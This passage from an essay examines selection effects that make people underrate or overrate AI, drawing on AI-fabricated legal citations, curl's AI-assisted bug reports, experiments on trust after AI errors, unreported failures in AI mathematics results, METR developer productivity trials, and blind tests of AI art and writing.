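The public record of lawyers and litigants filing AI-invented citations is unusually good. In the best-known case, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a public database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 712 decisions by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

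For the first six months, Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week about the database. But he told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Whether 2,334 entries is a lot depends on how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 20,000, about 12% led to an entry, but if there were 2 million, about 0.1% did. The database doesn't show the total, because it leaves out AI-assisted filings whose citations are all real. In the odds formula, the recognition rate for good filings is therefore zero. Charlotin says on his site that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

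The database also misses many failures. An invented citation gets into the database only if the person filing it doesn't check it, the other side or the judge notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. So 2,334 is closer to a minimum than to a full count of failures.

Courts often infer from the mistake itself that someone used AI. The database lists the AI tool only as "implied" for most entries from late April and early May 2026. The inference is usually fair, since few people invent a whole court case without AI. But a judge who reads a filing with sound citations has no similar reason to suspect that AI was used.

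A smaller British collection has the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't establish comparative error rates, so the gap doesn't show that lawyers are more careful. The figures don't include how many filings each group made with AI, and some entries are only suspected cases of AI use.

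In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at law firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This use could be anything from drafting a brief to tidying up an email.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, filed by people without lawyers in two broad categories of American federal case. It scored each complaint for signs of AI drafting and used complaints from before ChatGPT to set a threshold. Among later complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the share above the threshold was 13.9 percentage points higher than the pre-ChatGPT baseline.

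The AI-assisted complaints cited more legal authorities than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Cohen-Sasson found no sign that they won more often. The study included unremarkable AI-assisted filings as well as disastrous ones, and still didn't find that they did well. But the people who filed them were more often first-time filers, and may have had weaker cases to begin with.

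Federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer also increased, from an average of 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 afterwards. Even if AI had no effect on the quality of each filing, more filings by people without legal training would give judges more errors to write about.

Estimates of AI use vary greatly with the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. But one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

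The Stanford researchers calibrated the detectors using filings from Charlotin's database, because they could be sure AI had played a part in those. But the people who made those filings hadn't checked their citations, and a careful lawyer's AI-assisted brief may look quite different. If it does, the calibrated detectors could miss some of the best AI-assisted filings. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

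A test with a fixed set of questions can measure an error rate. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that AI tools made for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That is far higher than one would guess from a few thousand court decisions. But the rate is for the tools' answers, and a lawyer can catch a bad answer before it goes into a filing.

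Changes in the number of cases can be informative even when the total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. If people used AI for more filings over those months, the rate of detected errors must have fallen faster than the count. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The quarterly figures for 2026, including 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 for earlier years. The database had only 712 at the end of 2025, so he probably found about 230 older decisions after that, and he may also find more from the most recent quarters.

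### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, have seen both bad and good AI work. Outsiders send them reports of suspected security flaws, and for years the maintainers paid for the genuine ones. On 6 May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, complained in a post that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the post on his blog.

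This is much like the claim about toupees. In the same post, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI, and that those who had could expect extra questions to prove their own intelligence. Someone who had used AI to find a real flaw would have had good reason not to mention the AI.

But curl's own figures limit how many good AI reports could have gone unnoticed. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the project had averaged about two reports a week that year, that about 20% were "AI slop", and that by early July about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. That is roughly 54 reports, of which 11 were AI slop and 3 were genuine. Even if AI had found all three genuine flaws without anyone noticing, only 3 of 14 AI reports, about a fifth, would have been good.

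Stenberg also suspected that AI had written some of the worthless reports he couldn't confidently attribute to it. If he was right, AI's true record was even worse. His low opinion of AI was sound because the maintainers investigated every report, whoever seemed to have written it, so they would have seen any good AI report even if they mistook its source.

The first useful report that seemed to involve AI came in August 2025 from Big Sleep, a Google team already known for using an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the whole process "felt very human". If an unknown researcher had sent the same report without mentioning AI, the maintainers would probably have credited the researcher.

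In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's maintainers over two hundred potential problems, most of them found with an AI code analyser. The maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result. Worthless reports also kept coming. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg discussed both kinds of report. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, the day of the talk.

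The reports improved sharply soon afterwards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that AI slop was no longer a problem. The maintainers were again confirming 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and more of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. Almost all reports now involved AI. Reporters seldom named the tool they had used, but Stenberg could tell that they had used AI from the wording and from the very detailed duplicates that different people sent in.

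AI-written reports to curl are still easy to recognise. Stenberg complains that they run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, yet he finds them "typically accurate and correct". Since he recognises the good ones as easily as the bad ones, his impression of AI-written reports should be fairly representative.

Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but the end of cash rewards may also have put off people who were sending in junk for money. If so, typical output would have improved faster than the models did.

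When a scan is labelled with the tool that produced it, there is no question of who gets the credit. In May 2026 curl's maintainers received a scan of its code by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. They accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three as false positives. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent them 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers can check every claim in a batch like this, so they know how many were right and how many were wrong.

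### What people infer from an easy mistake

People who see an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it, even if they would have forgiven a human adviser for the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and much of the evidence for it comes from tools far simpler than a chatbot. In other experiments, people trusted algorithms more than human judgement.

The kind of mistake an AI makes may matter as much as the number of mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI as they would a person, and so expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for AI. They call this human projection.

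When judging people, it is sensible to infer low ability from a failure on an easy problem. Suppose someone is equally likely to be good or bad at maths. A good mathematician might get an easy sum wrong 2% of the time, and a bad one 30%. If the person gets it wrong, there is a 94% chance that they are bad at maths. On a hard problem, the good mathematician might fail 60% of the time and the bad one 90%, so a wrong answer raises the chance only from 50% to 60%.

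Suppose that a good model fails 10% of the time and a bad one 30%, however hard people find the question. A wrong answer then means a 75% chance that the model is bad, whether the question was easy or hard. Someone who reasons about the model as if it were a person will greatly overestimate that chance after a mistake on an easy question and slightly underestimate it after a mistake on a hard one.

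Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly and people averaged 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard.

Participants first estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would get a particular problem right. They then learned how the same model or person had done on a different problem, and revised their estimate. There were 911 participants in the ChatGPT group and 222 in the human group. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their estimates for a person, when they should not have fallen at all. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when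 it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

A field experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot for questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be useless, but a person might make that mistake. A recommendation for baby food would be just as useless and much stranger.

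The researchers paired wrong answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the more reasonable answers to 451 current or expecting parents and the stranger ones to 454 others. Confidence in Dewey's performance fell 80% further among parents who saw the stranger answers, and trust fell 75% further. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger answers picked the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

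Most of Dewey's answers were very useful. The viral failures of 2024 were also mistakes that almost no person would make, so the errors people most enjoy sharing may be the ones that most damage AI's reputation.

Projection can also make people overrate AI. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. People did better on the easy set (78% to 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% to 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But after 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a chatbot's manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal "black box".

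An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), looked at how far people generalise from one answer to another. It collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects ranging from maths to law. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. People might expect a model that can do college physics to manage elementary maths, but they wouldn't infer anything about how well it knows Japanese literature.

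This suggests that a single comic error may not much change people's opinion of AI's ability at unrelated tasks. Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. After a short interaction, people became too confident about what the larger models could do.

The most recent experiment casts some doubt on whether mistakes on easy tasks are especially harmful. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random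 price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what they thought a turn was worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

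The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. The estimated difference, adjusted and rounded, was 1 cent with a standard error of 1 cent, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 3 cents, about as much harm as two extra errors did. On a separate questionnaire, easy mistakes did lower people's general expectations of AI significantly more than hard ones. An exploratory analysis also found tentative evidence that easy mistakes put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

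Anthis and colleagues' participants may have paid little attention to difficulty because they had better information. They saw ten results and then a summary with the percentage of errors, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had to judge ChatGPT's ability from a single result. People who know that a tool failed three times in ten have less need to guess its ability from how silly the failures were. The tasks also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

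People also didn't react very strongly to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would value a turn at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents between those two groups, because people bid cautiously even after a nearly perfect demonstration. Some may have doubted their own ability to write the tool's instructions, which they had to do themselves.

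### Giving up after a bad start

Mark Twain observed that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In 2001 the organisation researchers Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect after this remark. People avoid whatever has gone badly for them, so they learn nothing more about it, and a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one.

Suppose a model does 70% of tasks well, and 1,000 people each try it once. It does well for 700 of them and badly for 300. If they all judged it by that one attempt, 700 would think it always succeeds and 300 would think it always fails. Their average estimate would be 70%, which is correct.

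Now suppose the 300 give up, while the 700 continue until they learn the true rate. The average estimate falls to 49%, because only the people who overestimated the model have corrected their estimates. Few people would conclude from one bad answer that a model always fails, but milder reactions would push the average in the same direction.

The gap can persist as the model improves. If it comes to do 90% of tasks well, the 700 will notice, but the average estimate will rise only to 63% because the other 300 still judge it by the old model. If those 300 each tried the new model once, it would do well for about 270 of them. If those 270 then kept using it and learned the true rate, the average would reach 87%.

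People in this example stopped trying, so the successes they might have seen never happened. Nobody mistakes AI work for a person's, so this isn't the toupee fallacy. Giving up may still be sensible for someone who has little time and another way to do the job. The mistake is to remain confident in their opinion of a tool they last used two years ago.

The parenting experiment shows how this can begin. After it ended, 3.3% of the parents who had seen reasonable mistakes used Dewey, compared with 1.3% of those who had seen strange ones. These percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The parents who didn't use Dewey had seen only its errors, and they missed the chance to learn that most of its answers were good. In a theoretical model, Dreyfuss and Raux show that projection can delay the adoption of an improving technology, though people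 who do adopt it may then use it for too much.

Curl's maintainers had to keep reading the reports, because any one of them might have described a real flaw, so they saw the change within weeks. People who had only heard about the problem had no such reason to revise their opinion. On 22 October 2026, about half a year after the worthless reports had all but stopped, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that a sizeable portion of users still seemed to think curl was suffering from them.

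## Selection effects that make people overrate AI

Most of the filters described so far hide AI's successes, but others hide its failures. Readers overlook AI's factual errors as well as its good paragraphs, and companies say more about the problems their models solve than about the ones they fail to solve. Someone could accept the toupee argument and still believe that most people overrate AI.

### Errors nobody notices

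Suppose a chatbot answers 100 factual questions, gets 20 wrong, and writes every answer in the same confident prose. A user who catches one error in ten will notice two. The user takes the other 18 wrong answers for correct ones, and so counts 2 wrong and 98 right, an error rate of 2% instead of 20%. If the unnoticed errors dropped out of the tally, as unnoticed toupees do, the user would count 2 wrong and 80 right, an error rate of about 2.4%.

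Better writing can make this worse by making errors harder to notice. Suppose an older model got 40% of answers wrong, with mistakes so clumsy that users caught half of them. It would have seemed wrong 20% of the time. If its successor is wrong 20% of the time and users catch one error in ten, it will seem wrong only 2% of the time. The true error rate has halved, but the apparent rate has fallen by 90%.

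Users catch far fewer errors when they couldn't have answered the question themselves, which is often why they asked a chatbot. Research mathematics is an extreme case. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten problems they had solved but not published. According to The Sociable, the organisers found that models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Someone who couldn't follow the proofs might have thought all ten were correct.

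In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions for the second batch of problems, with two or three referees for each. Few people who use a chatbot's answer at work can have it checked like that.

Even paid experts and their clients can miss invented sources. In 2025 an Australian government department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which had charged about A$440,000 for it. In October of that year, the Associated Press reported that the document cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model.

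Before that disclosure, though, most readers would have credited Deloitte for the report, not AI. The same goes for the AI-generated newspaper articles that contained invented quotations. An unnoticed error improves AI's reputation only if people know that AI did the work.

Whether someone is likely to overrate AI depends partly on whether they know which text it wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows the answer came from AI, so they can't mistake a good answer for a person's work, but they can still miss errors. Someone reading unlabelled text from other people can make both mistakes. The same office worker might trust a chatbot's answers too much and underrate the AI writing in their inbox.

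### Solved problems and unreported attempts

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, the mathematician Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He considers this bias against disclosing negative results one of the biggest obstacles to working out how often AI tools succeed. A person or company whose model makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to report it, and such a report would be less likely to go viral than a report of success.

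OpenAI's announcements during 2026 gave varying amounts of information about failures. In May one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without giving the number. OpenAI also measured its models' success rate on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, but it picked that problem because a model had already solved it.

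In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. He added that it hadn't spent much on each one.

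The September announcement was more informative. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had run the model on every Millennium problem that was still open and a few others. Six were open at the time, including the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open until November. So the model had failed on at least one famous problem in the same run.

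None of this casts doubt on the proofs. A single proof of a hard theorem shows that the model is capable of producing one, however many failures the company did not report. But to judge how reliable the model is, we need to know how many problems it tried.

OpenAI supplied that number with its next release, in October. The collection had 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results, and the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Counting each set as one success, the success rate was about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the 372 sets as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

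The model got 372 results from 4,000 attempts, which is a remarkably high rate for problems that mathematicians had left open. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. But a reader who saw only the results might suppose that the model could solve most of the problems it was given, when it failed to get a result on about nine in ten.

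Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, avoided this bias by fixing the list of problems before testing the models. Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's questions, and from the 652 still open, he chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

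These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then exhaust its budget before turning it into a form the computer accepts. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five of the 68.

Those extra attempts show why a success rate for a single solved problem can mislead. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the five conjectures on all six attempts and another on all four. Across the five, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded, but all 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures failed. If a company published only the results for the five, the model would seem to succeed 70% of the time.

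The choice of list matters as much as having one, because a success rate for "mathematics" means very little without a description of the problems. An earlier AI system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine of them, also about 3%. But *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch of First Proof. The people who set the First Proof problems had already found short proofs for them, whereas Bloom was looking for questions that had resisted a great deal of effort.

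A success rate also needs a date. When GPT-5.2 was new, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had solutions from any source, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Anyone who quoted the 3% score in November as a measure of the best models would have underrated them. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, according to djbinder.

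Mathematicians don't usually publish their failed attempts either, so reporting bias makes people overrate them too, and it doesn't necessarily favor AI in a comparison. The comparison becomes unfair if readers assume that AI and mathematicians made similar numbers of attempts for each success, since few mathematicians could seriously attempt 4,000 open problems in a lifetime.

### Feeling faster

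People can overrate AI even when they have done the work themselves and know exactly what AI contributed. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Fortune reports that the developers had expected AI to speed up their work, and afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

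The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the effect may have been slight, and the tools are now long out of date. The trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included no effect. But METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the gain, because developers had opted out of the experiment or withheld tasks from it.

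Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Nine take four hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps the tenth job out of the study, the researchers will find no saving.

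METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The filter made AI look worse, much as the toupee filter does for toupees, because it removed the tasks on which AI would have done best. Anyone who relied only on the measured figures to correct for the developers' overconfidence would have underestimated how much AI helped.

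Publicity then distorted the results again. Posts circulated claiming that new METR research had found an 18% productivity boost (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). That figure came from the ten returning developers, and METR had said the data couldn't support such a claim.

The gap between expected and measured time also appears on much shorter tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using 24 tasks that people could finish unaided in under five minutes. The easiest included naming an Olympic medallist and adding 27 to 56. Some participants predicted how long tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

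On average, people predicted that the chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds. It saved them 7.5 seconds, a difference that could have been due to chance. They were about right on how long the tasks would take without help, but they expected AI-assisted tasks to take 43 seconds, and those took 86 on average. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole task to take. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI made people ten seconds slower.

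People also underestimated how often they would turn to AI. Participants who only made predictions said they would use it for 33% of tasks, while those who had the choice used it for 47%. The two groups were different people, so the study can't show how far off any individual's prediction was.

Experience with AI made the illusion stronger. In the third study, people first did two tasks, either with AI or without it. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, while the others chose it for 27.7%, and they were more likely to think it was faster. Like readers who never learn which AI texts they missed, they got practice without feedback. Showing them how long each task took might have helped.

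Part of the explanation may be that AI made the work feel easier. It reduced the mental effort people reported by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had predicted. Someone who found a task less tiring could easily think it also went faster.

Yu and colleagues measured time and effort on trivial jobs, so their results don't show whether people overrate the quality of AI's work or its usefulness on a week-long project. Someone could overestimate how much time a chatbot saves and still underestimate how well it writes. The participants also saw all of the work, so their errors came from self-assessment, not from a selection effect.

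### Which way the errors run

A reader affected by several of these effects can end up too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI, and they can't tell which from their own experience. For example, a reader might receive 1,000 AI texts, of which 100 are clumsy and 900 read well. They recognise 80% of the clumsy texts as AI-written but only 10% of the well-written ones, and they catch 10% of the factual errors in the well-written texts they recognise.

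Suppose first that 700 of the 900 well-written texts are sound and 200 contain a serious error. The reader recognises 80 clumsy texts and 90 well-written ones, of which 70 are sound and 20 contain a serious error. They catch 2 of those errors, so they count 88 good texts and 82 bad ones, and estimate that 52% are good when the true figure is 70%.

Now suppose that 400 are sound and 500 contain a serious error. The reader recognises 80 clumsy texts, 40 sound ones and 50 with errors, but catches only 5 of the errors. They therefore count 85 texts as good and 85 as bad, and estimate that 50% are good, when the true figure is 40%. The two tallies are almost the same, but the reader underrates AI by 18 percentage points in the first case and overrates it by 10 in the second.

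Whether people overrate or underrate AI overall has to be measured, and the broadest evidence is about forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly all were too low. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

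Forecasts that turn out too low don't prove that people underrate AI because they notice mainly its failures. A forecaster can know exactly what current models can do and still expect progress to be slower than it is. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He couldn't have mistaken the models' good results for a person's, because benchmark scores are labelled with the model's name. Superforecasters also underestimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, but revenue depends on customer demand as well as on what the models can do.

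The toupee fallacy could still have contributed, because people who underrate current models start from a lower point when predicting future ones. Todd's scores are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if everyone had judged current models accurately and underestimated the pace of improvement.

In surveys that Anthropic published in *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. But the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

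That is some evidence against the toupee argument. Anthropic's staff presumably see far more work that they know was done by AI, including good work, than most people do. If noticing mainly failures had badly lowered the public's opinion, we would expect the public to rate current models much lower than the staff do. The surveys suggest that any gap is small, at least on the questions Anthropic asked.

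But they don't rule out the fallacy. Two groups can agree and both be wrong, and the staff's judgement isn't an independent measure of what AI can do. People can also learn from the news that AI has passed some test, and say so in a survey, but still believe from the emails they get that it writes badly. And someone who underrates AI's prose and overrates its accuracy may give the same overall verdict as someone who has judged both correctly, because the two errors can cancel out.

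## Tests that do not depend on noticing

A fair test of AI work starts with a list of works fixed before anyone judges them. The researcher knows where each work came from, so good AI works are counted even if no reader would have recognised them as AI.

Researchers have three main ways to test AI capability without relying on people to notice AI work. They can ask judges to compare human and AI works without telling them which is which, draw a random sample of a model's outputs and grade every one, or secretly submit AI work to people who expect work by humans. All three remove the bias that comes from noticing mainly failures. But somebody still has to choose the works, and that choice can introduce its own selection bias.

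### The AI art test

In Scott Alexander's 2024 test, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten sorted 50 pictures into human and AI art. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that the median participant got 60% right. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made, as were six of the ten most popular. Even among the 1,278 people who said they utterly loathed AI art, the top two favourites were AI pictures.

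People who make AI art had sent Alexander their work, and he threw out the many submissions with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar faults. He also avoided most pictures in the house style of the image generator DALL-E, because everyone already knew it was AI. For the human pictures, he used prestigious works, including paintings by Gauguin and Basquiat, but avoided text and tangled bodies, which AI handled so badly that they would have shown the artist was human.

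Each AI picture had therefore gone through at least two rounds of selection, one by the person who submitted it and one by Alexander. Suppose an image generator produces an excellent picture one time in 20. Someone who makes 60 pictures has a 95% chance of getting at least one excellent one. If 26 people each did that and submitted their best, about 25 of the 26 pictures on show would be excellent, even though the generator had failed 19 times in 20. The exhibition would be good evidence that the generator can produce excellent pictures, but almost no evidence of how often it does.

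Alexander made this point himself, writing that leaving out the faulty pictures made the test "unrepresentative of a world where many AI images will have these errors". He added that people who hated AI art but picked an AI favourite weren't necessarily deluded. They might be tired of seeing bad AI pictures in one style, and he had excluded both the bad pictures and the style. That complaint is about typical output, which the test didn't sample. The headline of Landymore's article, *Even People Who Hate AI Art Appear to Actually Prefer AI Art*, omits this caveat, though the article says much further down that participants saw "only the cream of the crop".

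The preference for AI art was also slight. Six of the ten most popular pictures were AI-made, when about five would be expected if origin made no difference, since 26 of the 50 pictures were AI-made. Chen and colleagues found that 55.6% of everyone's favourites were AI-made, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged. Some of this may have been a preference for Impressionism, because most of the most popular AI pictures were in that style and the test had only one human Impressionist painting, an unpopular Gauguin. With the Impressionist pictures removed, human works took the top two places and AI pictures took four of the top ten.

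Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about whether the comparison was fair. One objected that a skilled curator had selected which AI pictures the judges saw. Another replied that the human art was curated too, since it included some of the most famous paintings in the world, and that nobody proposes comparing average AI art with a three-year-old's scribbles. A third suggested taking random works by artists of known skill and random outputs from image generators. Someone replied that this was still selection, by artist instead of by picture, and that the right comparison depends on what you want to measure.

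That reply seems right. An art director who will look through 60 pictures and use one needs to know how good the best one is, but a shop that plans to generate 1,000 product pictures and publish them unchecked needs the results from the random sample.

### Blind ratings of poems and stories

The result of a blind comparison also depends on who the judges are. A digital artist who tried an early version of Alexander's test was very good at picking out the AI pictures. She disliked one he admired, of an ancient gate, because its ornaments didn't resemble anything when she looked closely. She thought AI art often looks good to people who aren't artists but terrible on inspection. Among the participants, professional artists identified 66% of the pictures correctly, somewhat more than the rest.

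Expertise may matter for poetry as well. In one of Porter and Machery's 2024 experiments, people who tried to tell ChatGPT 3.5's poems from those of well-known poets were right 46.6% of the time. In the experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, different participants rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The newsletter writer Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that scoring below 50% suggests people could see some difference between the two kinds of poem but mislabelled them. The ratings came from general readers, and a poet might have ranked the same ten poems very differently.

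Chakrabarty and colleagues tested both kinds of reader on the imitations of famous authors by trained writers and AI models. Readers saw unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI passage and chose the better-written one. The study summarises their choices as an odds ratio, which is the odds of picking the AI passage divided by the odds of picking the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and the square root of the ratio is the odds of picking the AI passage.

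When the models wrote from instructions and examples, readers with the same training as the human writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13), while general readers chose it about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82). Someone who tested only one group would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who tested only the other.

The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the 57% is an average across many people who liked different things, not a measure of a shared taste for AI prose.

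Experts no longer preferred human work after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. The experts then chose the AI passages 58% of the time, and general readers chose them 70% of the time. The AI passages beat the human ones on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. A test of prompted chatbots alone would have fairly measured how they did under those conditions but underestimated what the technology could do. The passages were short, though, so neither result shows that AI could write a good novel. The models date from 2024.

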